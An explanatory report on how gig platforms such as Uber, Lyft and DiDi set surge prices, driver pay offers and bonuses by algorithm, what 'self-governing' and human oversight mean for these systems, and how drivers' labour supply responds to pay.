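# Surge pricing and algorithmic pay in gig work, and whether such systems can govern themselves

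## What do gig platforms set by algorithm, and what would self-governing mean?

A gig platform is a company whose app matches customers with workers and pays those workers by the job, usually as contractors. The most familiar are Uber and Lyft, which sell car rides. Others deliver meals and groceries, send electricians to people's homes, or hand out data-labelling tasks online. About 435 million people earn income through such companies, according to a World Bank estimate cited in Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Uber (2026) reported 9.7 million drivers and couriers a month in the last quarter of 2025, with total earnings of more than $24 billion for the quarter.

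Software sets the price and pay for most of these jobs, usually without a person approving each decision. Whether such a system can govern itself depends on what it decides and what "govern itself" means.

### The parties and the contract

A ride involves a customer, a worker and a platform. Meal delivery also involves a restaurant. The worker supplies the labour and usually the vehicle, fuel and phone. The platform runs the app, collects the customer's payment and passes part of it on. The share it keeps is its take rate, which changes a good deal depending on whether taxes, insurance and outside fees are deducted first.

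Platforms tend to present themselves as go-betweens. In its *Revenue Recognition* policy, Uber says that where it acts as an agent, it does not control the service drivers give to customers, and it treats drivers as independent businesses that buy a matching service. It accepts primary responsibility in markets where it sells the ride itself.

That status shapes how a platform can direct people. An employer can assign an employee to the Friday night shift, but a platform that classes its drivers as contractors leaves them to choose when to log on, where to wait and which jobs to turn down. It cannot order anyone to keep working, so it raises what the next job pays. Human Rights Watch lists other means of control, including task allocation, ratings, performance monitoring and account suspension, but these mainly affect people who are already working. Pay is the main way to get someone onto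 the road at a particular hour. After studying Uber drivers for nine months, Rosenblat and Stark concluded in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) that the company promoted them as free and independent entrepreneurs while holding significant indirect control over them.

Employment law gives platforms a further reason to steer with prices instead of orders. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), evidence of direction and control creates a presumption that the worker is an employee, which the platform must disprove. Steering with prices only partly avoids this presumption, because the use of automated systems to organise the work is also a relevant fact. Most of the directive's effect is still to come, since all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing it into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU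 countries met the deadline*.

Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's job of assigning work, setting pay, monitoring and disciplining. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term in *Working with Machines*, a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study of gig work in India, take five defining features from earlier research: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, decisions that take effect automatically, contact with a system instead of a person, and low transparency. In meal delivery, the software also handles dispatch, arrival estimates and completion targets, and *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes couriers who receive minimal instructions from companies that hold vast amounts of data about them. Automation is now so common in the business that the International Labour Organization's *Convention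 concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) includes it in the definition of a digital labour platform.

### What the software sets

Uber shows customers a price before they request a ride, and varies it by route and time. Surge pricing may temporarily raise the price in a small area when requests outnumber available drivers. The increase is meant to make some customers wait or give up and to attract more drivers to the area.

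For years Uber calculated a driver's pay from the time and distance of the trip. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported the move to what Uber calls upfront fares. Under this system, the driver sees a fixed pay offer before accepting a trip, and the offer is not calculated from a published rate per mile and minute. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists inputs including the trip's estimated length and duration, surge, traffic, how busy the destination is, how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly, and past earnings in the area. It does not give their weights.

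Platforms also pay bonuses. Uber's *Real-time and in-advance monitoring* describes two: Quest, for drivers who work consistently, and Consecutive Trips, for those who drive when riders most need them. Bonuses influence drivers over a longer period than surge pricing does, since a driver who is a few trips short of one has a reason to stay logged in even when the next job pays poorly.

Software also chooses which worker sees the job. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, call this matching step the most important algorithm at Lyft, where most of them worked. Sending the nearest driver is often not the best choice. In their example, driver A is three minutes from a first rider and driver B is two minutes away. A second rider appears a minute later, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, the two pickups total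 twelve minutes. If A takes the first rider and B the second, they total eight. So Lyft collects requests and free drivers for a few seconds, scores every plausible pairing, and picks the set of pairings with the highest total score.

### One job from request to payment

Suppose a customer opens a ride-hailing app at six in the evening and enters a destination. The app shows a price of $30, surge included, and an estimated wait. The customer accepts, and the request joins the current batch. A few seconds later the software pairs it with a driver, whose phone shows an offer of $20 along with the time and distance to the pickup and to the drop-off. The driver has a short time to accept or decline. If the driver declines, the software matches the request again.

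Uber says it automatically adjusts the fare for unexpected traffic, construction or long waits after a driver accepts an offer. According to Uber's *All new Upfront Fares*, waiting fees, tips and bonuses are separate from the offer and reach the driver's balance as Uber pays them out.

The platform has kept $10 of the original $30, a take rate of one third before taxes, insurance and outside fees. If those cost it $4, the take rate after them is a fifth. Nobody chose either fraction, because the software computed a price for the customer and an offer for the driver, and the company's share is the difference. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, a notice to drivers in California, defined the service fee this way, as what the rider pays minus what the driver earns. Before the change, the fee there was 25 per cent.

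After the drop-off, the driver waits for another job. Utilisation is the platforms' term for the share of logged-in time a driver spends on jobs. The rest is standby time, which is unpaid when drivers are paid by the job. The drop-off location therefore affects the driver's hourly earnings almost as directly as the $20 did, and the matching software influenced that location too.

### Four senses of self-governing

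People use "self-governing" of these systems in at least four senses, which have little to do with one another.

A system is self-adjusting if its prices change without anyone's approval. Surge pricing is the standard example. Uber says surge "automatically goes into effect" when requests spike unexpectedly. In this sense, pay and prices already run without a person in the loop at busy times.

A self-tuning system goes further and updates its own parameters, the internal numbers from which it computes its decisions. The best-documented cases concern matching, not prices. Lyft's software keeps an estimate of what a free driver at a given place and hour will go on to earn. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before stopping and another earns $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225. After each match the software corrects the estimate:

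new V(here) = V(here) + α × [r + γᵈ × V(there) − V(here)]

V is the estimated value of being in a place at a time, r is the money from the trip, d is how long the trip takes, γ is a discount that makes later money count for less, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a driver takes a $45 trip from Oakland, where the current estimate is $225, to a place where it is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip implies a value of $245 for Oakland. With α at 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises by a tenth of the $20 difference, to $227. When drivers sit idle there, the estimate falls. The new estimates are used to score the next batch, seconds later. Lyft put this system into all its markets in 2021. In month-long tests, it cut the number of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13 per cent.

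Uber's version is slower and in one respect more autonomous. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a model that Uber retrains weekly and has deployed in more than 400 cities. When the model's accuracy drops, the matching software automatically relies on it less. Uber's engineers say this lets them run the system worldwide without manual intervention.

A self-regulating company sets its own limits. In 2024, without any law requiring it, Lyft guaranteed that drivers would receive at least 70 per cent of what their riders paid each week, after deducting taxes, insurance and other outside fees. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), which studies the change, treats such an arrangement as an alternative to minimum pay laws. The software still computes every fare, within a limit that the company set and can change.

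In a worker-governed system, the people the platform pays decide the rules. A full example would be a cooperative whose drivers own the app and vote on its rates. Uber tried a small part of this in California starting in 2020, letting drivers choose their own multiple of its standard fare while it kept control of the app's rules. About a year later, Uber returned to its earlier pricing, saying it wanted to encourage more ride requests.

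"Self-governing" can mean that a pricing system adjusts itself or that workers govern it, and a system can do one without the other. Surge pricing on an ordinary platform adjusts itself, but workers do not govern it. A drivers' cooperative might prefer a fixed printed tariff.

### Adjusting a price and choosing an objective

A system can change a million prices a day while people decide what the changes are for. Uber's bonus budget is an example. Staff used to divide the money between cities and types of incentive in spreadsheets, based on experience and past spending. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that replaced this process. Each week it forecasts how riders and drivers will respond to different amounts, then searches for the budgets that maximise a quantity called *obj*, within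 a total budget and a minimum and maximum for each incentive in each city.

The software picks the budgets, but people pick the total, the floors, the ceilings and the objective, *obj*, which the engineers define only as something important to the business. The engineers also built in some of their own beliefs, for instance that an extra dollar of incentive never does harm and has no more effect than the one before it. They also added a penalty that keeps the result near a reference allocation.

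Self-tuning leaves this division in place. Lyft's software updates its estimates every few seconds, but its engineers decided that the estimates should measure drivers' future earnings. Uber's engineers chose utilisation and throughput, the number of trips served, as the rewards for its matching model. Small details in such choices can matter. Azagirre and colleagues describe the reward from a trip as the driver's dollar earnings in one passage and as the trip fare in another. When the platform's share is constant, earnings and fares rise and fall together. When it varies from trip to trip, software that maximises fares may favour trips that are worth less to the driver, and the learning procedure would not correct this.

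No published evidence shows a gig platform letting its software choose its own objective. This is only weak evidence that none does, since most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from company engineers who decide what to publish. The closest thing is a mention of "more flexible optimization across objectives" in Uber's plans for future work. That would let software trade off several goals against each other, but people would presumably still choose the goals.

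Kumar and Narayanan asked 16 gig workers in India who decided on orders, pay and incentives. Many named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore", and the study treats this as a mistaken belief about an automated process. The workers were probably mistaken about individual orders, but they had a point that people decide the rules behind them.

### What "under oversight" adds

A system is under human oversight when people outside its loop can monitor it as a whole, change it and stop it. Uber's automatic rule for relying less on an inaccurate model is useful, but it is not oversight because it is part of the loop. The dashboards and anomaly alerts that Uber's engineers built alongside the rule help with oversight if someone watches them and has the authority to act.

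Whether overseers can see what a system is doing depends partly on its design. Lyft's team used a weighted sum of factors for its driver values because it considered deep learning too opaque for such a critical component. Uber's later model is a deep neural network, which its engineers check by comparing its estimates with what drivers went on to earn. Lyft could also stop its system, and tested it by switching it on and off for a month everywhere the company operated. But the overseers at both companies work for the platform, so they will mostly look for the failures that the company cares about.

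In human review, by contrast, a person reconsiders one decision about one worker, at that worker's request. One worker in the Indian study sent the app a selfie in the company T-shirt, as required, and received a penalty for not wearing it. A reviewer could quickly settle that by looking at the photograph. Review would do little about a forecasting error that made every offer in a city 5 per cent too low, because each driver would see only a slightly poor offer and have nothing to compare it with. Finding that error would take someone with access to all the offers.

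## How does an algorithm arrive at a surge price and a pay offer?

A surge algorithm searches for the market-clearing price, at which customers request as many rides as drivers will supply. The pay offer comes from a related calculation, since the platform also needs a driver to accept the trip. Uber used one formula for both numbers for years but now computes them separately.

### The price that clears the market

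Suppose a concert has just ended. At a price of p dollars a ride, customers near the venue request 320 − 10p rides an hour and drivers supply 10p. At the usual price of $10, customers request 220 rides and drivers supply 100, so 120 requests go unfilled, and who gets a ride depends on who tapped first or stood nearest a car. At $16, customers request 160 rides and drivers supply 160, so the platform shows a multiplier of 1.6.

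The extra $6 closes the gap because sixty customers decide to walk, wait or take the train, and drivers supply sixty more rides. How far the price has to rise depends on how drivers respond. If none of them responded, supply would stay at 100 rides and the price would have to reach $22 before requests fell to match. Customers would then pay more than twice the usual fare and no more people would get rides, which is why the measured size of drivers' response matters so much to the case for surge pricing.

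The example also assumes that a higher fare reaches the drivers. If the platform kept the extra $6, no more cars would come and only the customers would adjust.

### Finding the price

No platform knows these two formulas in advance, so the software works in a loop. It counts requests and free drivers in a small zone, changes the price, waits, and counts again. Starting from $10 in the example, it counts 220 requests against 100 rides and raises the price. At $13 it counts 190 against 130 and raises the price again, and at $16 it stops. Later the crowd thins out and customers request only 200 − 10p rides. At $16 there are now 40 requests for 160 rides, so the software lowers the price until it returns to $10, where requests and rides both equal 100.

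The delay before drivers arrive makes a surge price hard to set. If drivers need ten minutes to reach the venue and the software raises the price every two minutes while they are on their way, the price can overshoot and attract too many cars. Updating the price less often avoids this but leaves passengers waiting longer. Engineers have to choose how often the price updates, the size of the zones and the largest permitted change, and these choices affect what drivers earn.

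Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, used Uber data from Manhattan, where the company updated the surge multiplier in each small zone every two minutes. They compared the multiplier with slack, which they define as the number of idle drivers divided by the number on their way to a pickup. The multiplier rarely rose above its ordinary level when slack was above 1, but it climbed steeply when slack was below 0.3. They concluded that Uber's software reacted to slack or to something closely connected with it.

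### Wild goose chases

Low slack is a warning because ride-hailing can break down in a way that street taxis cannot. A ride-hailing driver spends time travelling to each customer, and that time grows when free drivers are scarce. If L drivers are working, I of them are idle, an average trip takes t minutes and an average pickup takes T minutes, the number of trips they can complete each minute is

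Q = (L − I) / (t + T)

When fewer drivers are idle, the top of the fraction grows because more drivers are busy. The bottom also grows, because the remaining idle drivers are spread more thinly and each pickup takes longer. Suppose there are 100 drivers, trips take 15 minutes, and the pickup time doubles whenever the number of idle drivers falls to a quarter of what it was. With 16 idle drivers and five-minute pickups, the drivers complete 252 trips an hour. With one idle driver and 20-minute pickups, they complete 170, because at any moment 57 of them are driving to pick up customers and only 42 are carrying passengers.

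Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase. A price that is too low causes it, because the extra requests use up the idle drivers. Drivers then complete fewer trips and earn less, and some log off, which makes the shortage worse. Cutting the price at this point reduces the number of rides, while a large enough increase always ends the chase. In their model, the chase starts when slack falls below a threshold between a quarter and a half. In Manhattan in the winter of 2016–17, slack was below a half in 11.4 per cent of half-hour periods and below a quarter in 1.36 per cent. Customers cancelled far more often as slack fell towards this range.

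Castillo and colleagues estimated that a price 30 per cent below the best one would reduce welfare, meaning the value of the rides to customers minus the cost of drivers' time, by 41 per cent, while a price 30 per cent above it would reduce welfare by less than 4 per cent. The exact figures come from a draft and depend on assumptions about what customers would pay, but the asymmetry comes from the feedback. A platform that had to charge one price all week would therefore set it high, at about the 92nd percentile of the prices it would otherwise charge. By this argument, surge pricing mostly lets a platform charge less in quiet hours, and a ban would raise the ordinary fare.

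A platform can also prevent this failure without raising the price by refusing to send drivers beyond a certain distance, though customers may then wait without knowing when a car will come. In the published version of their work, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl acknowledge that some changes to matching also prevent the failure, but find that surge pricing performs better. Knoepfle worked at Uber. The 2017 analysis assumes that the software dispatches an idle driver the moment a request arrives, but Lyft's batching already works differently. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has tested software that learns when to delay a match, as described in *EXHOLD* (2026) and its successor, *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026).

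The gain from surge over a workable uniform price is also much smaller than the loss from a collapse. Castillo (2020), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated from Uber data in Houston that surge raised total welfare by 3.53 per cent of gross revenue compared with uniform pricing. Riders gained 6.97 per cent, which implies that drivers and Uber together lost.

### A concert and a New Year's Eve

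In *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, Hall, Kendrick and Nosko compared a night in New York when surge worked with one when it failed. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko was at the University of Chicago, and Uber gave him data but did not pay him.

On 21 March 2015 an Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden, and the number of people opening the Uber app nearby rose to four times its normal level. Over the next 75 minutes the surge multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 and was above 1 for 35 of them. The number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. Requests rose much less than app openings, because many people saw the price and left or waited. The share of requests that ended in a trip held steady, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. Drivers earned $3,520 from trips in that period after Uber's fee, compared with the $3,078 the same trips would have paid at ordinary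 fares.

In the early hours of 1 January 2015, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. The multiplier had been 2.7, and fares dropped to their ordinary level. A few lucky riders took the available cars, expected waits rose sharply, and a much smaller share of requests ended in a trip.

The outage is the better evidence, since surge stopped because of a fault rather than a change in demand. It shows clearly that the high price had been holding requests down to what drivers could serve. It is much weaker evidence that the high price had been bringing drivers out, because the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many were working. Hall and colleagues could write only that supply "likely dwindled", although a footnote treats the lack of response as established. They also concede that drivers may have gone to Madison Square Garden because they knew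 a concert was ending and expected easy pickups.

### Why a multiplier makes drivers choosy

Multiplying the fare adds more to the pay for a long trip than for a short one, so when surge is brief, a driver can earn less by accepting a short trip. Suppose ordinary pay is $1 a minute, the multiplier is 1.6, the driver never waits between trips, and surge ends after ten minutes. A 40-minute trip pays $64, because the multiplier in force at the start applies to the whole trip. A 10-minute trip pays $16, and 30 minutes of ordinary driving afterwards bring the total to $46, which is $18 less than the long trip pays.

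A driver who can tell the trips apart therefore has a reason to refuse the short one and hope for a longer one. Customers then wait longer, and drivers who accept everything get more than their share of short trips. If the platform replaces the multiplier with a flat $6 on any trip that starts during surge, the driver earns $46 from either the long trip or the short trip followed by 30 minutes at the ordinary rate, and no longer has a reason to refuse the short one.

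In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) developed a general theory that informed Uber's change from multiplicative surge, which scales with the trip, to additive surge, a flat sum with some adjustment for very long trips. They wanted a pay rule that is incentive-compatible, meaning that a driver does best by accepting every job offered. If market conditions never changed, a constant rate per minute would be enough. When a market switches between ordinary and surge periods, each trip also affects whether the driver will be free when earnings are high. Under multiplicative surge, a driver can then earn more by refusing short trips during surge and long trips outside it.

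Drivers can also have a reason to decline trips before surge starts. Suppose surge will start in ten minutes and last for ten. A 40-minute trip accepted now pays $40, while a 10-minute trip followed by a surged 30-minute trip pays $58. With the flat $6, the second choice pays $46, so the gain from declining the long trip falls from $18 to $6. Garg and Nazerzadeh found more generally that some pay rule will always make drivers accept every surge trip, but if surge is far more lucrative than ordinary time, no pay rule will make them accept every ordinary trip.

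Their formula for the pay on a trip of τ minutes is

w(τ) = m × τ + z × q(τ)

Here m is a rate per minute, z is a sum of money, and q(τ) is the probability that the market will have switched between surge and ordinary conditions by the end of the trip. If surges last 15 minutes on average and ordinary periods last an hour, q is about 45 per cent for a 10-minute surge trip and 77 per cent for a 40-minute one, and it never exceeds 80 per cent. The extra payment rises quickly with trip length and then levels off, so a flat sum approximates it well.

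The flat $6 works poorly when surge lasts. If surge continued for the full 40 minutes, a driver could fit in four 10-minute trips. With the multiplier, these would pay $64 in total, the same as one long trip. With the flat $6, they would still pay $64 but the long trip would pay only $46, so drivers would start refusing long trips instead. Garg and Nazerzadeh therefore suggest that a multiplier may be preferable when high demand lasts all day.

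"Driver Surge Pricing" uses data from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that multiplied drivers' pay during surges. From 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers in early 2017, it estimates how much accepting a given trip changed a driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes. It then recalculates pay with flat bonuses, keeping total spending the same at each level of surge. The multiplier had undervalued short trips, and the flat bonuses made short and long trips roughly equal in value to drivers. The simulation assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under flat bonuses as they did under the multiplier.

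Keeping total spending the same is an important condition. In the invented example, any flat sum makes the two choices equal, and $6 is the sum that leaves the short trip's pay unchanged. If 10-minute and 40-minute trips were equally common, the multiplier would pay extras of $6 and $24, so a platform would have to offer a flat $15 to spend as much as before. Offering $6 would also remove the distortion, but it would cut drivers' pay. Incentive compatibility determines how pay should differ between trips, but the company still decides the total.

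### A rule under which accepting every trip is best

A trip's value also depends on where it ends and when it starts. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) gives the example of a Super Bowl game that will end in ten minutes. Software that balances supply and demand in each place at each moment sends a driver away from the stadium on a cheap trip, and that driver can make at most $5 after costs over the next half hour. A driver who refuses the trip and waits ten minutes gets a $50 fare and makes $25. Refusing also helps riders, because it leaves a car where people will soon need one.

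Their pricing rule looks ahead to prevent this. The software plans a short period in advance, for instance half an hour in five-minute steps, and works as follows:

1. It assigns drivers to riders, or tells drivers to move or stop, so that the total value to riders minus the drivers' costs is as large as possible.
2. It sets a price for every combination of origin, destination and starting time. At these prices every rider willing to pay more than the price gets a ride, and no driver could do better on another route.
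3. Where several sets of prices meet these conditions, it uses the one that leaves drivers with the least.
4. If a driver refuses a trip, it imposes no penalty and makes a new plan from wherever everyone now is.

Ma and colleagues prove that a driver can then do no better than accept every trip, as long as the other drivers do the same. Prices rise before the game ends instead of jumping afterwards, and a trip to a quiet suburb pays enough to make up for the poor prospects there. Drivers who are in the same place at the same time can also expect the same earnings from then on, so none of them gains from a lucky assignment.

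The third step is surprising because the proof depends on choosing, from the prices that clear the market, the ones that are worst for drivers. A rule can therefore leave drivers with nothing to gain from refusing work and still pay them the least that market-clearing prices allow.

The proof also assumes that the platform and the drivers know all supply and demand over the planning period, that riders are unwilling to wait, and that drivers all have the same costs, stay until the period ends and do not care where they finish. A driver who wants to finish near home violates the last assumption. The rule is best treated as a standard for judging real prices, and a multiplier that depends only on where a trip starts cannot meet it.

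### Separating the fare from the pay

When Uber began operating in the United Kingdom, it calculated fares from distance and time and kept a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). Surge multiplied the fare, so a driver's pay rose in the same proportion. In 2017, Castillo and colleagues could still treat Uber's share as constant from hour to hour, though it differed between drivers who had joined at different times.

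The link between riders' prices and drivers' pay weakened in stages. By 2017 Uber and Lyft were quoting customers a total price before the trip instead of a rate and a multiplier. Around 2019 Uber began replacing drivers' multipliers with flat sums. By then, according to Garg and Nazerzadeh, riders' prices and drivers' pay were set separately, so the ratio between them could vary from trip to trip. Fixed upfront pay offers followed in many American cities, as The Markup reported in 2022, and Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. The American dates are hard to pin down because Uber has published no known timeline, according to *FairFare* (2025), a paper on a tool for collecting drivers' trip data.

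When a platform sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, the fare depends on what the customer will pay and how many rides are available. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, the driver's pay has to be just attractive enough that drivers accept every requested ride and do at least as well as they could elsewhere. They also require the platform to pass on roughly the revenue that riders generate in each period. They describe this as a business constraint taken from practice, and a company could drop it.

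An invented example shows what can happen without it. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay $30, and the software predicts that a nearby driver has a 50 per cent chance of accepting $16, an 80 per cent chance of accepting $18 and a 90 per cent chance of accepting $20. If a refusal loses the trip, the platform would keep an average of $7, $9.60 or $9, so software that maximises the platform's margin offers $18. If the customer had agreed to pay $40, the averages would be $12, $17.60 and $18, and the software would offer $20. The customer pays $10 more, and the driver receives $2 of it. The platform's take rate, before taxes, insurance and outside fees, rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Uber's real calculation also includes other factors, such as the driver's chance of getting a next trip.

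The same freedom could also bring pay closer to the rule that Ma and colleagues proposed. A single sum can include compensation for a long pickup or a quiet destination, which a published rate per mile cannot easily do. It helps that drivers can see what they are accepting. Under the older system, they often could not see a trip's destination before the pickup, and some phoned customers to find out and cancelled the trips they disliked. Garg and Nazerzadeh regard well-designed pay as a step toward showing drivers the destination, since drivers who know it will refuse bad trips unless the pay makes up for them.

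A driver who sees an $18 offer can't tell whether the software chose it to balance the value of different trips or to find the least a driver would take. Only records of many fares and payments can show which.

### Heat maps and bonuses

A pay offer reaches a driver who is already close enough to serve the customer, so platforms use maps to move drivers beforehand. Uber's heat map, shown to drivers who are logged in and not on a trip, colours the areas where surge is in force. Under multiplicative surge, an area might be labelled "1.6x". Under additive surge, the label is a sum such as $7.80, added to the driver's ordinary pay for a trip from there. Lyft has a similar feature called Bonus Zones.

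In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue that having the worst driver shortage is not enough reason to give a zone the largest bonus. A bonus can attract drivers from neighbouring zones, keep drivers in the zone from logging off, and persuade people who are offline or working for a competitor to log on. But the platform must also pay it to every matched driver in the zone, including those who would have been there anyway.

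Suppose a platform can already match 40 drivers in a zone, each match is worth $10 to it before any bonus, and a $1 bonus would bring in two more drivers. The two extra matches are worth $18 after their bonuses, but paying the bonus to the other 40 drivers costs $40, so the platform loses money no matter how many customers are still waiting. In a zone with ten drivers and the same response, the bonus earns $18 and costs $10. Whether a bonus makes money depends on how many extra drivers it brings in for each one already there, and on what the software can do with them once they arrive.

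Xu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lyft, built this reasoning into software that recalculates a whole map between updates, which at Lyft come every two minutes. The software predicts where drivers will go, matches them to customers, works out what one more driver would be worth in each zone, and adjusts the bonuses. It keeps within a budget and limits the difference between neighbouring zones, so that drivers do not abandon one street for the next. Mild limits reduce profit only slightly. In a New York City case study, which was computed rather than tested with drivers, the method raised profit after bonuses by 2.4 to 8.4 per cent over the best competing method. The software maximises the platform's profit, and it treats a payment to a driver who was already there purely as a cost.

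Completion bonuses such as Uber's Quest also change what each trip is worth. A bonus of $60 for 20 trips averages $3 a trip regardless of length, so it favours short trips, much as additive surge does. Each remaining trip is worth more as the driver nears the target. After 15 trips, each of the remaining five is worth an extra $12, and after 19, the last is worth an extra $60, so a driver will reasonably accept almost any offer. The software that sets the next pay offer and the software that sets the bonus therefore affect each other, even if different teams run them.

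Prices and bonuses are less useful when there are too many drivers. The usual example is airports, where drivers wait in a virtual queue, sometimes for hours, hoping for one good fare. *Managing ride-sourcing drivers at transportation terminals* (Liu, Yin and Subramanian, 2025) reviews how platforms respond, which includes changing the commission on airport trips, telling drivers how long the wait is, and closing the queue when it is full. Each method has drawbacks. Drivers who know the expected wait may become more willing to join, and those the platform turns away tend to park in nearby streets until a place opens. The paper proposes a lottery for places in the queue, which changes how long drivers expect to wait without changing the price. The idea has been tested only in theory and simulation.

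### Software that learns how much to spend

In the systems described so far, engineers write the rule and the software applies it to fresh counts. DiDi has gone further with driver bonuses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Subsidy*, describe a controller that resets a single number for a whole city, called λ, about every two minutes. A fixed formula then converts this number into a bonus on each order:

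bonus = ½ × (C + 1/λ) × r

Here r is the platform's revenue from the order, and C is the largest share of revenue that the platform will spend on bonuses over the day, including a small tolerance. Each order's bonus is capped. λ represents how tight the budget is. If C is 5 per cent and λ is 10, an order worth $20 carries a bonus of $1.50. If the controller lowers λ to 5, the bonus rises to $2.50.

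The system must spend enough at lunchtime without running out of money by the evening. DiDi trains its software on records of past days in several cities, because learning by trial and error would cost real money and might exhaust the budget. Based on the day so far, the software generates plausible ways the rest of the day could unfold, using a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. A second model then works out which value of λ would lead to the generated outcome. In a live test, the system increased completed rides by 1.59 per cent and the total value of bookings by 2.06 per cent under the same budget limits. Neither figure measures drivers' hourly earnings.

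People set the limits and the target, as they do with Uber's weekly bonus budgets. The simple formula that turns λ into bonuses crudely assumes that the chance of a driver completing an order is proportional to the bonus. Drivers' responsiveness therefore drops out of the calculation, so two orders with the same revenue get the same bonus even if one is much harder to fill.

The formula also uses no information about the individual driver, so two drivers who receive the same order under the same conditions see the same bonus. Chen and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because highly personalised incentives can raise concerns about fairness among drivers who face similar conditions.

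## Do drivers respond to higher pay as the algorithm assumes?

Surge pricing relies on drivers supplying more rides when each ride pays more. In the concert example, a price 60 per cent higher brought 60 per cent more rides. Economists measure this response as the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly pay rises by one per cent. The example assumed an elasticity of 1. Estimates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers range from below zero to about 2, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measured pay and over what period.

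### Daily income targets

If the elasticity were negative, surge pricing would lead drivers to work fewer hours. Suppose a driver aims to make $200 a day. At $20 an hour this takes ten hours and at $25 it takes eight, so a 25 per cent rise in pay shortens the day by 20 per cent. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that taxi drivers tended to stop earlier on days when they were earning more per hour, as if each stopped on reaching a daily target.

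The economist Henry Farber argued in papers from 2005 and 2008 that such findings came mostly from errors in the records. Hourly pay is the day's earnings divided by the hours worked, so a mistake in the hours produces the opposite mistake in the pay. If a driver earns $200 in ten hours every day, but the record for one day shows eight hours, pay that day looks like $25 an hour. If it shows twelve and a half hours, pay looks like $16. This error, called division bias, makes the records link high pay with short days even though the driver's pay and hours never changed.

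Farber studied New York taxi drivers again in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) and found that only a small fraction worked less when pay was higher. Drivers' responses varied considerably, and those who did not learn to work more when pay was higher tended to leave the job. The hours a driver had already worked strongly predicted when the driver would stop, which suggests tiredness more than an income target.

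Some evidence still supports income targets, though. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) found that New York taxi drivers were more likely to stop work when they had recently earned well, while earnings from earlier in the shift mattered less. This is a problem for surge pricing, because a driver in the middle of a surge has just earned well.

Evidence from taxis applies only partly to ride-hailing. A taxi driver usually pays a large fee for the cab at the start of a shift, so the main decision left is when to stop. An Uber driver also decides when to start, sometimes more than once a day. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, counted 131 starts a day for every 100 Uber drivers at work, compared with 114 for every 100 American workers in a national survey.

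In *Dynamic Pricing in a Labor Market* (2015), Chen and Sheldon used Uber's data to test whether its drivers work toward daily income targets. Drivers worked more when surge raised their earnings, and the data showed little sign of daily targets. Chen worked for Uber for a time and kept stock options in the company.

Surge prices rise partly because drivers are staying at home, which makes it hard to tell from surge data how drivers respond to pay. When Chen, Chevalier and colleagues plotted the share of drivers at work in each hour of the week against average pay in that hour, the two moved in opposite directions. Pay peaked around 2 a.m. on Saturday and Sunday, when the bars close and few drivers want to be out. Anyone who looked only at that chart would conclude that higher pay drives people off the road. Storms and heavy traffic can also raise pay on days when fewer drivers want to work.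 To measure the response properly, a researcher has to vary pay independently of how unpleasant the driving is.

### Experiments with drivers' pay

In *Uber versus Taxi* (2021), Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, the last of whom worked for Uber, tested how drivers respond to higher pay by offering random samples of Uber drivers in Boston a contract modelled on a taxi lease. Drivers who bought the lease for a fixed sum kept Uber's usual percentage of their fares while it lasted, and some offers also added money to each fare. If Uber's fee is 25 per cent, removing it raises a driver's pay for a trip by a third, from 75 cents to a dollar for each dollar of fare. The drivers' response implied a labour supply elasticity of about 1.2, and a higher one among those who accepted a lease.

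Many drivers turned down leases that would have made them better off. A $50 lease that replaces a 25 per cent fee breaks even at $200 in fares, so a driver who usually takes $400 would gain $50 without driving more. Perhaps these drivers disliked paying a fixed sum when the gain was uncertain. Software that predicted their choices from expected earnings alone would have been wrong.

Uber ran a much larger experiment in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. *Reservation Wages and Workers’ Valuation of Job Flexibility* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2020) analysed its effects on 333,172 drivers. Twice a week, Uber sent drivers a timetable of hours in which it guaranteed a minimum fare multiplier, and a randomly chosen group got a guarantee 0.1 higher than the others. Drivers received the larger of the guaranteed and surge multipliers, so a guarantee of 1.2 added nothing when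 surge was 1.5. On average, the higher guarantee raised expected pay by about 40 cents an hour, or 1.8 per cent.

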